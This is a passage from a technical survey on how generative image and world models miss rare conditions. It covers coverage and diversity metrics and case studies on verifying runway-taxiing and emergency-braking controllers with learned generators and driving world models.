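Stronger guidance raised the main score, the share of photographs with a partner. It also more than tripled the surplus of near-repeats and slightly raised the share of photographs with nothing similar, from 12.7% to 13.9%. These figures come from one comparison with one model. Salvy and colleagues, who also studied DiT-XL-2, found that stronger guidance improved coverage of photographs that were already covered but barely changed it for the uncovered ones. Neither result suggests that guidance brings back missing images, even though average coverage improves.

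Compression can also remove a rare feature. Some diffusion models generate a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels, so they cannot produce anything the decoder cannot draw. A tester can check for this loss by compressing and decoding a real photograph of glare. If the glare is missing with every compressed code the tester tries, the full generator cannot produce it. Even if the glare survives, the diffusion model may never generate the code for it.

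Distillation trains a fast model to imitate a slow one in a few steps. The fast model will have at least the slow model's gaps, and some training methods add new ones. For example, some methods minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), which averages over the images that the fast model makes. Leaving out a mode of share *e* then raises the divergence by only −ln(1 − *e*), or about *e*, instead of making it infinite. The consistency model in the table, built to generate images in a few steps, produced nothing similar to 43% of bedroom photographs, against 27% for iDDPM, though the two scored about the same for realism. The comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation, since engineers can also train consistency models directly on data.

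Diffusion models generally lose less variety than GANs, as both *CADMA* and Salvy and colleagues report across several image sets. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026, including that of Pfrommer and colleagues on guidance, identifies ways diffusion models can still lose variety. But the GANs and diffusion models compared date from 2024 or earlier and make single pictures of objects, faces or rooms, so the size of the gaps in current driving models is still unknown.

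### Counting objects and inverting photographs

Samples from a generator show only what it can make. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presents two ways to find what it fails to generate.

"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" used a segmentation network to label every pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes with one of 336 object classes, then compared the average area of each class between the two sets. A GAN that generated churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Among bedroom generators, an early model, WGAN-GP, lacked beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, a newer model, matched the real scenes on those objects but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

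The Fréchet distance between the object areas in generated and real images, computed from their means and covariances, summarises the differences in one number. It was 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN's distance was still about four times the 5.6 measured between two random samples of real bedroom photographs.

The second method starts from a real photograph and searches for the closest image that the generator can make. Searching the latent codes of a large GAN directly often fails, so a poor match might not mean that the generator is unable to make the image. Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator into early and late layers and searched only for an input to the late layers. The late layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they cannot reproduce a fence, the whole generator cannot either. The search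 recovered the generator's own images with over 99% accuracy, so it is unlikely to have caused the failures.

On real photographs, the generators replaced large human figures and fences with plausible background instead of blurring or distorting them. Rarity was not the only cause of these gaps, because the church generator left out people even though they are more common in the photographs than some objects it drew, such as fountains.

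The object counts have three weaknesses for finding glare. A network that labels objects does not measure the sun's height or the haze it causes in a lens. Averages for separate classes can also be correct when a combination is missing. For example, a generator might produce the right numbers of trucks and bright skies but never a truck in front of a bright sky. Finally, if a condition appears in 0.5% of images, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 examples, with a standard deviation of 7, so moderate shortages are hard to distinguish from chance.

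Inversion doesn't require a list of classes, but the tester needs a suitable photograph to start from. A good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the generator would produce the image, because the late layers may be able to produce images that the whole generator never does.

### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a generator can make. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a generator chooses among *N* equally likely images, a sample of *s* contains a repeat with probability of about

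$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N},$$

which reaches one half when *s* is roughly the square root of *N*. The test has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of *s* images.
2. Let a computer pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.

The tester checks batches of different sizes for duplicates. If batches of size *s* contain duplicates about half the time, the generator can make roughly *s*² different images.

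For two GANs trained on photographs of celebrities, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find duplicates. That suggests each GAN could generate about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. A third GAN needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on small pictures of objects, duplicates appeared in batches of 500 aeroplanes, 100 trucks and 50 cars. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the GANs had not just memorised their data.

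An earlier theoretical result had predicted such small numbers. A discriminator with *n* parameters can fail to distinguish the real distribution from one with only about *n* log *n* images, up to a factor that depends on the error allowed. In what they describe as a crude first test, Arora and Zhang trained GANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated number of faces grew nearly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

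These results come from older GANs and are not estimates for current generators. The test can also understate a generator's variety. If one image makes up 10% of the output, duplicates appear quickly even if the other 90% is highly varied. Blurred images are hard to judge, and Arora and Zhang could not get a clear result for bedrooms.

Checking a batch of generated images for duplicates is nearly useless for finding a rare gap. If a generator makes a million equally likely images and then loses the 0.5% that show glare, the batch size at which duplicates become likely falls by only 0.25%. The test also uses no real photographs, like a Good–Turing estimate from generated drives, so a generator that makes only midday scenes passes easily if it makes a million different ones.

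### Recall and coverage from nearest neighbours

Comparing generated images directly with real ones requires a measure of similarity. Pixel-by-pixel differences work badly, because shifting a picture by one pixel can change nearly every pixel value. Most methods instead run each image through a pretrained vision network and use the resulting list of numbers, called features, as the image's position in a high-dimensional space.

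Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, describe the version of precision and recall that had become standard by then. Around each generated image *y*<sub>*j*</sub>, draw a sphere that just reaches its *k*-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images *x*<sub>*i*</sub> that fall inside at least one of these spheres:

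$$\text{recall} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\,x_i \in \textstyle\bigcup_j B(y_j, r_k(y_j))\,\big].$$

Precision measures realism by swapping the roles of real and generated images. Katz and colleagues measured the recall of their runway generator more simply, with a fixed distance between pixels.

Recall can overstate coverage because some spheres are too large. A sphere grows with the distance from a generated image to its neighbours, so a strange image, such as a smear that resembles nothing else, gets a very large one. Real photographs of glare may fall inside it and count as covered even if the generator never produces glare.

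Naeem and colleagues therefore draw the spheres around the real images, which contain fewer outliers. Their coverage score is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\,\text{some } y_j \in B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\,\big].$$

Their matching score for realism, density, counts how many real spheres contain each generated image and divides by *k*.

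One advantage of coverage is that its value for a perfect generator is easy to calculate. If real and generated images come from the same distribution in equal numbers, each of the *k* nearest neighbours of a real image is equally likely to be real or generated. The chance that all *k* are real is about 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so expected coverage is 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. Naeem and colleagues recommend *k* = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which gives an expected coverage of 96.9%.

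But a rare real image can also have an oversized sphere. Suppose only one of the 10,000 real images has glare, and *k* is 5. Its fifth nearest neighbour must be an ordinary image, so the glare image's sphere extends to ordinary images, and a generated midday scene can fall inside. Glare then counts as covered even though the generator has never produced any. To avoid this, the sample needs at least *k* + 1 examples of the condition. If the condition appears in 1 image in 10,000, that takes about 60,000 images on average.

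Salvy and colleagues found such spheres when they examined a poor generator trained on small pictures of objects. They drew spheres with *k* = 5 around 50,000 real images, and 1,627 of the spheres contained at least one generated image. Four of them each contained more than 10,000. Those four were centred on odd photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seemed to have two legs. When they capped each sphere's radius at the median, only 19 spheres contained any generated images.

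### Why an average score hides a rare gap

Even with well-chosen spheres, coverage is an average over all real images. If 0.5% of them show glare and the generator never produces it, coverage falls from 96.9% to about 96.4%. Choosing slightly different test photographs could easily hide that change.

The most widely used score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is less sensitive still. It reduces each set of images to the mean and covariance of its features, as if the features followed a normal distribution, and computes the distance between the two normal distributions. For a single feature, the formula is

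$$d^2 = (\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2 + (\sigma_P - \sigma_Q)^2.$$

Suppose ordinary images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on this feature, and glare images, which make up 0.5%, have a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation. The full set then has a mean of 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 and a variance of 1 + 0.005 × 0.995 × 25 = 1.124, so its standard deviation is 1.060. For a generator that produces only the ordinary images,

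$$d^2 = 0.025^2 + 0.060^2 \approx 0.004.$$

Moving every image by 0.065 standard deviations would produce the same distance. In one dimension, two large samples could still reveal the difference. With 100 independent features of this scale, however, chance differences between the means of two samples of 10,000 images would add about 0.02 to the distance, five times as much as the missing mode adds. The distance also shrinks with the square of *e*, so losing a mode half as common produces about a quarter of the distance.

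A generator can even get a perfect score without producing the missing mode. If it produces a single normal distribution with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 1.060, the Fréchet distance is zero. But it makes images beyond 4 on this feature, where most of the glare lies, almost 50 times less often than it should.

### Criticism of the scores, and the replies

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that all current measures of realism and variety are flawed. They collected known failures from earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a small test with artificial data and a fixed rule for passing. They then applied the tests to six pairs of measures.

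In one test, the real data have ten modes and the generator loses nine, either one at a time or all nine gradually together. Of the six scores for variety, only coverage and a probabilistic version of recall behaved correctly in both cases. In another test, the real data have two modes and the generator produces one wide cluster over both. All six scores failed this test. They also failed when real and generated data differed completely in one feature but matched in many others, because the matching features outweighed the difference. The scores could miss a loss of glare images for the same reason, since glare may change few of the features that a pretrained network computes.

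Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They defend their use of artificial data against the objection that it is unrealistic, arguing that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accept that an imperfect score can be useful if its users know its flaws. Their benchmark is lenient in one respect for testing controllers, because passing a test in which 90% of the data disappears doesn't show that a score would detect the loss of 0.5%.

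In response, Salvy and colleagues propose a new score, Clipped Coverage. It counts the generated images in the sphere around each real image, up to a maximum of *k*, and rescales the average so that it falls linearly with the share of bad images. A score of 0.4 should then mean that the generated set covers the real data as well as a mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise. On the benchmark of Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Coverage passed 7 of the 14 tests of basic behaviour, including both mode-dropping tests and the one with a single wide cluster. The best of the six earlier scores also passed 7. Salvy and colleagues dispute the failure on the test where the generator adds invented modes, arguing that coverage should fall because fewer images remain for the real modes. They also consider some pass marks too strict, such as a required 0.95 where their score reached 0.947. But the new score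 still fails when only one feature differs.

They also tested a rare mode by gradually adding trucks, which the generated set lacked, to a real set of about 20,000 images from eight other classes. Clipped Coverage fell measurably when trucks made up 0.125% of the real set, about 25 images, and even at a tenth of that share. This is more sensitive than the earlier arithmetic might suggest, because everything except the trucks stayed fixed and they could compare scores with and without them. A tester with one generator and one set of photographs has no such baseline. In another of their experiments, scores for the same mixture of images varied between subsets of ImageNet with a standard deviation of up to 0.008. Losing a mode that makes up 0.5% of the images should lower the score by only about 0.005.

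*CADMA* addresses a different flaw, that one generated image can make many real ones count as covered. It prevents this by pairing images one-to-one, and it also caps the radius of each sphere at the average. When researchers moved images step by step from nine classes into a tenth, so that the correct score was known, CADMA's score was off by 0.039 on average, against 0.051 for Clipped Coverage and 0.239 for ordinary coverage. Because of the radius cap, an isolated real photograph may have nothing nearby even if the generator is excellent, so generator failures don't account for all of the "none nearby" column in the table above.

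The name of the "mode dropping" score in *CADMA* could mislead a tester, because the score covers only real images that have some similar generated images, but too few. It excludes real images that have none, so the score can improve as a generator loses its last glare images.

### Naming the condition or holding a photograph of it

A tester who suspects that low sun is missing can learn much more by checking for it directly than from an average score. The simplest check is to count how many generated images show it, by eye or with a detector. Detector counts can mislead when the condition is rare. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of glare images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 10,000 real images, 50 of which contain glare, it flags about 145, 45 of them correctly. In 10,000 generated images with no glare, it flags about 100. A tester comparing the raw counts would conclude that the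 generator makes about two-thirds as much glare as it should, even though it makes none.

With real photographs of glare, the tester can compute coverage for those photographs alone. A gap that lowers overall coverage by half a point then lowers glare coverage to near zero. Even a sample of thirty photographs is useful, because if they are a random sample of glare images and all of them are covered, the uncovered share is below 10% with 95% confidence. This works only if the features register glare. If the vision network places a glare photograph close to a midday frame of the same street, the photograph counts as covered when it is not. A person can check whether the glare survives by inverting the photographs, as Bau and colleagues did.

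The tester doesn't always have to name the missing condition in advance. *CADMA* reports that the real pictures with no StyleGAN-XL image nearby included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters, which nobody had listed beforehand. But this method can find only conditions that appear in the real collection. If the tester uses the training data as the reference, as Bau and colleagues did, a condition that no camera recorded is missing from both sides of the comparison. A generator that produces only midday scenes can then get a perfect score if the training data contains only midday scenes. Fresh recordings are a better reference, although a new set of 10,000 drives has the same 37% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 condition as the first set.

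## Case studies: aircraft taxiing and emergency braking

Researchers have put generators into closed loops with controllers on two small tasks: keeping an aircraft near the centreline of a runway and stopping a car behind a stationary vehicle. In both cases, the generator replaces a simulated camera, whose "real" images come from the flight simulator X-Plane or the driving simulator CARLA. This makes gaps in the generator easier to study, because researchers can use the simulator to produce the missing conditions.

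### A generator trained on 200 metres of runway

Katz and colleagues studied a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State. A camera on the right wing faces the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, *p*, and its heading error, θ. A simple law then sets the steering angle:

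$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta.$$

An aircraft that is parallel to the runway but 5 metres to one side steers back at 3.7 degrees. The network comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) and has only 32 units across its three hidden layers.

For training data, Katz and colleagues took 10,000 X-Plane images at random positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off. All the images came from a 200-metre stretch that starts about 300 metres down the runway. AirNav's *Grant County International Airport* lists the runway as 3,048 metres long, so the data cover about a fifteenth of it. Katz and colleagues cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and reduced it to 8 by 16 pixels in a way that brightens the runway markings. They then shifted the pixel values so every image had the same average brightness.

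The generator's two latent numbers were meant to capture what changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Because most verification tools accept only simple, fully connected networks, Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN and then distilled it into a smaller network. They tried two distillation methods, both of which produced a network with four hidden layers of 256 units.

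In the adversarial version, the small network learned to fool the original GAN's discriminator. It collapsed and appeared to produce only views between the centreline dashes. The supervised version kept the dashes. Its small network learned to copy the large generator's image for the same state and latent code, with a small reward for fooling the discriminator.

The difference between the two losses may explain this. A runway image that shows only the gap between two dashes is realistic, so a network that never draws a dash can still fool a discriminator that judges images one at a time. The supervised loss, however, rises whenever the small network leaves out a dash that the large generator draws.

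Katz and colleagues measured the difference by finding the closest image that each small network could make to every training image. They used a neural network verification tool designed to find the true minimum distance, so a large distance is unlikely to mean that the search failed. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The supervised network's distances were smaller and varied less. Its worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the adversarial network's worst match lacked large parts of the dashes.

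This comparison used the same 10,000 images that Katz and colleagues had used for training. It could therefore reveal a mode lost in training or distillation, as it did here, but a condition absent from all 10,000 images could not affect the score. The comparison also doesn't show whether the collapse would have hidden a failure, because Katz and colleagues verified the controller only with the supervised network. The collapsed network might even have made the proof harder, since a controller has less information for steering when no dash is in view.

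### What the taxiing proof covers

The first verification results revealed the flawed images near the ends of the latent range. To avoid them, Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of both latent numbers from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which removed 36% of the permitted latent space.

They then divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and proved two results for the images that remained. First, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The verification was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. Second, if the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

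Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) tightened the second result in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The older method rounds the set of reachable states up to whole cells after every step, so the excess accumulates. The new method combines two steps into one calculation before rounding, and tracks how each steering command depends on the state that produced it. This shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240. With a coarser grid or a less well-trained controller, only the new method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But it used the same generator and latent range, so the tighter proof covers the same images as before.

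Researchers already knew that one kind of image outside that set could cause trouble. Katz and colleagues mention that the earlier stress test, which introduced the controller, had found sequences of pixel noise that could guide the aircraft off the runway. This finding does not contradict the proof, because the generator does not add such noise. Katz and colleagues leave combining noise with generated images to future work.

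In a later test, *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel as the aircraft taxied from 322 to 422 metres along the runway, well inside the stretch Katz and colleagues had recorded. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. After 381 simulated runs, the researchers concluded that it could not meet the requirement of coming within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90% probability. This requirement is much stricter than staying on the runway, so the result does not contradict the proof either.

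### Searching the flight simulator directly

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a similar controller without using a learned generator. The system, TaxiNet, was an experimental Boeing prototype that also used a camera on the right wing. X-Plane rendered every image, and a tool called VerifAI chose the test conditions.

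Boeing supplied the network without describing its training images, so the testers could not aim their search at known gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned how Boeing had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures are for this copy, but the results were qualitatively the same for both networks.

The search varied six quantities: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. The aircraft started within the first 2,000 metres of the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, between 6 am and 6 pm. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay that close for the rest of the 30-second run.

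In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Fremont and colleagues then repeated the failing runs, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading. The aircraft passed every time, so the steering law was sound and the network's image-based estimates had caused the failures.

Plots of the results against each condition showed three groups of failures. In the early morning, TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light. It also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where an intersecting runway interrupts the centreline and edge markings. That range makes up 7.5% of the starting positions, so about 300 of the 4,000 runs would have started there.

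The third group was harder to explain because TaxiNet performed poorly from 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, when the runway was bright and easy to see. Heavy cloud made the results worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. Comparing the images, Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they ran the simulator under a clear sky at different times of day, with and without shadows. Without shadows, the large afternoon swings in performance disappeared. They could not have run this test on a generator whose latent numbers have no assigned meaning, because it would have no setting for turning shadows off.

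A tyre mark had a negligible effect, although it was a more obvious possible cause of failure. Fremont and colleagues originally drew one on the runway and varied its position and appearance, then removed it from the study for this reason. Torfah, Junges and colleagues later suggested in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021) that a long stretch of skid marks might cause a series of errors large enough to push the aircraft off the runway. This was an illustration, not a test result, but the experiment with a single mark does not rule it out. A tester who checked a generator only for tyre marks would still have missed all three conditions that did cause failures.

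### Comparing the two taxiing studies

The two studies used different networks, so their results don't show the same controller passing its tests with a generator and then failing in a fuller simulation. Katz and colleagues verified the 32-unit controller, while Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's system and their own copy of it. The small controller might perform better on a dim morning, for example, because its images all have the same average brightness.

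The runway is probably the same, although Fremont and colleagues do not name the airport. They place the intersection about 1,450 metres along their runway. According to AirNav's coordinates, exactly one runway crosses runway 04 at Grant County, about 1,520 metres from either end. The 70-metre difference could come from measuring from a different starting point. Torfah and colleagues' published test script for the same case study also converts local time to Greenwich time by adding eight hours, which is correct for Washington State in winter.

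If so, Katz and colleagues trained their generator on images taken about 300 to 500 metres along the runway, roughly a kilometre before its intersection. Those images would not include the view from the intersection, so the recall test could not reveal the gap. The early-morning light and the moving afternoon shadow were probably missing too, since Katz and colleagues describe other weather conditions and times of day as future work.

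The proof leaves open how the small controller behaves at the intersection, but a few runs in X-Plane from the right starting positions could show this.

### Retraining on the conditions that failed

Fremont and colleagues found the failures in X-Plane, so they could use the same simulator to produce new training images. In their first three attempts, they kept the training set the same size. In another three, they added 20% more images and continued training the first new network.

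| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New sample with more images near the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random sample, plus 20% more of the same | 85% | not given |
| Random sample, plus 20% from conditions found by a failure search | 82% | not given |
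| Random sample, plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | not given |

Most of the improvement came from covering the full range of conditions. Training on the evenly spread sample removed the network's dependence on time of day and cloud, but it still handled the intersection badly. Fremont and colleagues therefore raised the share of images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The resulting network rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Elsewhere it did worse than the networks trained on the broader samples, which suggests that the fixed number of images was too small to train the network well both at the intersection and on the rest of the runway.

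The last row of the table suggests that adding training images of one known failure may not repair a controller. Extra intersection images lowered the overall success rate from 82% to 73%, while the same number of ordinary images raised it to 85%. An automatic search had found the right area, with about 95% of its samples between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, but adding images from that area brought no overall gain. Differences of a few points may be due to chance in training, and Fremont and colleagues do not report repeated training runs to check this.

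They consider even the best result, a 14% failure rate, clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype never intended for deployment.

### Emergency braking with a narrow range of images

Cai and colleagues also introduced a braking task, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Twenty times a second, the controller estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes. A GAN produces the image from the distance and four latent numbers. The verifier covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into a 100-by-100 grid.

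Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 starts in each cell and found at least one crash in 3,463 cells. They proved 2,669 cells safe, which left 3,868 undecided. Rounding caused most of the difficulty. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, but a car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels only 1.5 centimetres between two images. If the verifier rounds up to whole cells after each step, a nearly stationary car appears able to enter the next cell, then the one after that, until it reaches the obstacle. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they rounded after every step, so the 2,669 come from rounding after three steps.

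Running the controller less often also reduces the rounding error, because the car moves farther between images. At ten images a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, but the number of cells with crashes rose by 1.7%.

The proof covers a very small part of what this generator can produce. The network description gives each latent number a standard normal distribution, but the verifier allows only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random number from that distribution falls in this range about 0.8% of the time. For all four to do so, the probability is

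$$0.008^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about four in a billion. The permitted images at any one distance are therefore probably almost identical. If other latent codes produced darker scenes or different lighting, the proof would leave them out even though the generator could make them. By comparison, Katz and colleagues kept 64% of their latent square. Cai and colleagues note that wider latent ranges would require faster or more precise verification methods.

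### Resolving every cell

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues finished this benchmark, deciding all 10,000 cells with the same GAN and the same narrow latent range. More than half of their proofs worked backwards from a collision to show that the car could not reach it. They also built a colour version with a new generator, which they call a world model. The table includes structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of image quality that compares the local patterns of brightness and contrast in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

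| Generator | Verified by | SSIM | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

So the only complete result is for the generator with the lowest image quality. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the GANs reproduce a scene's average brightness but lose its structure. In the colour version, they had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

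Nearly all of the 3,464 cells with a crash contain starts from which no controller could prevent one. At full braking, the simulated car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from a speed of *v* it needs about *v*²/(2 × 7.93) metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. Roughly 3,300 cells contain at least one start from which even immediate full braking would come too late. If the GAN hides a dangerous condition, the missed failures are among the 6,536 cells proved safe.

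### Giving the latent numbers a physical meaning

The colour world model has one latent number, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. This makes the proof much easier to interpret. For each cell proved safe, the car stops in time whatever the height of the sun in each generated frame.

A named range also makes omissions easier to see. This model varies only the sun, and its training frames came from 240 drives in a single CARLA town. It cannot vary rain, fog or the street.

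It is harder to judge how well the model reproduces a low sun. The state of the car determines eight underlying patterns, and the sun's height changes the strength and brightness of each pattern before the network combines them into an image. The sun's height then adjusts the finished image's colour channels in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues chose this design to keep the scene's geometry tied to the car's state. The model can readily make the whole scene darker or warmer in colour. A shadow or patch of glare that moves with the sun would be harder to represent, because the model would have to build it by blending patterns that stay in place. The shadow that disrupted TaxiNet moved across the image in this way.

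The fidelity scores do not settle the question. Akinwande and colleagues generated one image for each of 2,487 test frames and averaged the results over all heights of the sun, so the average could hide a poor match at low sun. They gave the world model the correct height of the sun but set the GANs' latent numbers to zero, which put the GANs at a disadvantage. The GANs' training data are unpublished. If Cai and colleagues trained the GANs on different CARLA scenes, some of the gap in scores reflects the change of scene, and if they trained them on the test frames, the GANs' scores are too high.

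For the taxiing task, the scores were closer together. The large runway GAN reached an SSIM of 0.855, the small supervised network 0.849 and the best new model 0.904. The small gap between the first two suggests that supervised distillation reduced average image quality only slightly. However, this comparison also used only the central latent code for each state. A generator that produced the same view for every code could score just as well, so the test cannot detect the kind of collapse Katz and colleagues found.

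The colour benchmark originally used an attention-based network to estimate distance, but Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network that is easier to verify. In a trial with 10 hours of GPU time, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was larger and more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres against 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

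Akinwande and colleagues had no formal guarantee linking the generator to the camera, so they had to measure its fidelity by experiment, and they compared it only with CARLA frames. They plan to train world models on real camera data next, which would show whether the same design can reproduce the variation in real road images.

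## World models that turn collisions and failed grasps into successes

In the taxiing and braking studies, the generator produced only the camera images. A separate equation of motion determined how the vehicle moved, so a car that braked too late hit the obstacle regardless of what the images showed. A world model replaces both the camera and the equation, so the tester often has to judge the outcome from the generated frames.

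Those frames can show the right scene, such as a low sun and a stopped truck, followed by a safe ending that would not happen in reality. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this tendency optimism bias. They define it as the probability that the generated video ends in success when the real outcome would be a failure:

$$o = P(\text{success in the generated video} \mid \text{failure in reality}).$$

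Neither a count of glare images nor a coverage score can reveal this error, because every frame may closely resemble a real one even when the model predicts the wrong outcome for the action. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, that a plausible future does not show that a model has captured the effects of an action. To find the error, a tester has to take a case known to end badly and replay it in the world model.

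### Why the recordings end well

Three widely used driving datasets, nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM, contain almost no collisions, according to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. The risky moments in them nearly always end safely.

Robot datasets have a similar gap. They consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues note that failed attempts are rare, filtered out or missing. A model trained on such data gets many examples of a gripper closing around a cup and lifting it, but very few of a gripper closing beside the cup and lifting nothing.

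There is a further problem, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, state as a small theorem. Let *x* be a scene and *a* an action, and suppose that the data contain only one action for each scene, *a* = π(*x*). Take any model *f*(*x*, *a*) that predicts success or failure. Then the model

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

ignores the action and makes exactly the same prediction as *f* on every training example. Training therefore cannot favour *f* over *h* on the strength of its fit to the data. In a driving log, for example, cars that approach a stopped truck brake. A model that has learned "cars stop behind stopped trucks" fits the log as well as one that has learned "braking stops the car", and the two differ only when somebody asks what happens without braking.

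The theorem shows that a model can ignore the action without penalty, but it doesn't show that trained models do so. Real datasets also contain many similar scenes with slightly different actions, which give the model some evidence of what actions do. Experiments are needed to determine whether this evidence is enough to make the model use the action.

### Replaying real collisions

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested world models on 100 dashcam clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. In each clip, the car carrying the camera has a collision. The researchers started each model about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact and gave it the current frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. They then watched each generated video and recorded whether it contained a collision.

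They tested two open models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), and their own "neutral" world model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving. To check for the opposite error, they also ran all three on clips without a collision. The table gives the share of generated videos that contained a collision.

| World model | 100 crash clips, 0.5 s before impact | 50 ordinary clips from MM-AU | 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes |
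|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Vista and GEM showed few collisions when started half a second before impact. That leaves little time for anything else to happen, so uncertainty about the future cannot explain the low figures. Both models showed even fewer collisions when started earlier.

The researchers sorted the videos without a collision into four groups:

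- The car with the camera left the path it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping.
- The other vehicle kept pace with the car so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze or degraded.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user faded out of view.

Departing from the given path was the most common error for both Vista and GEM. These departures, together with matched speeds and frozen scenes, made up nearly two-thirds of the 100 clips. One real clip ends in a side collision after a van crosses in front of the car. Vista made the van vanish, and GEM stopped the car.

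Departures from the given path are a particular problem when testing a controller. If the controller fails to brake and the generated car slows down anyway, the video hides the mistake that the test was meant to find. A loop like the one in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, where a separate simulator moves the car and the traffic, should limit this error, because the tester can check for collisions using the simulator's positions instead of the video.

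On ordinary driving, the neutral model scored about as well as Vista and GEM, or better, on three standard measures of how closely generated video resembles real video. These measures do not reflect the gap between 9% and 86%.

The neutral model was trained differently from the other two. About half of its training examples came from 6,194 MM-AU crash clips, and the rest came from ordinary driving in nuScenes. Training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The 86% reflects both changes together. It also reflects the similarity between training and test footage, because the test clips come from a separate part of the same accident video collection. Performance on crashes filmed elsewhere could be lower.

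Labelling by hand adds some uncertainty, since a light contact can look like a near miss at 512 by 320 pixels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 percentage points. A larger uncertainty is how well the result applies to newer driving world models, which the study did not test.

### The pedestrian-dummy trials

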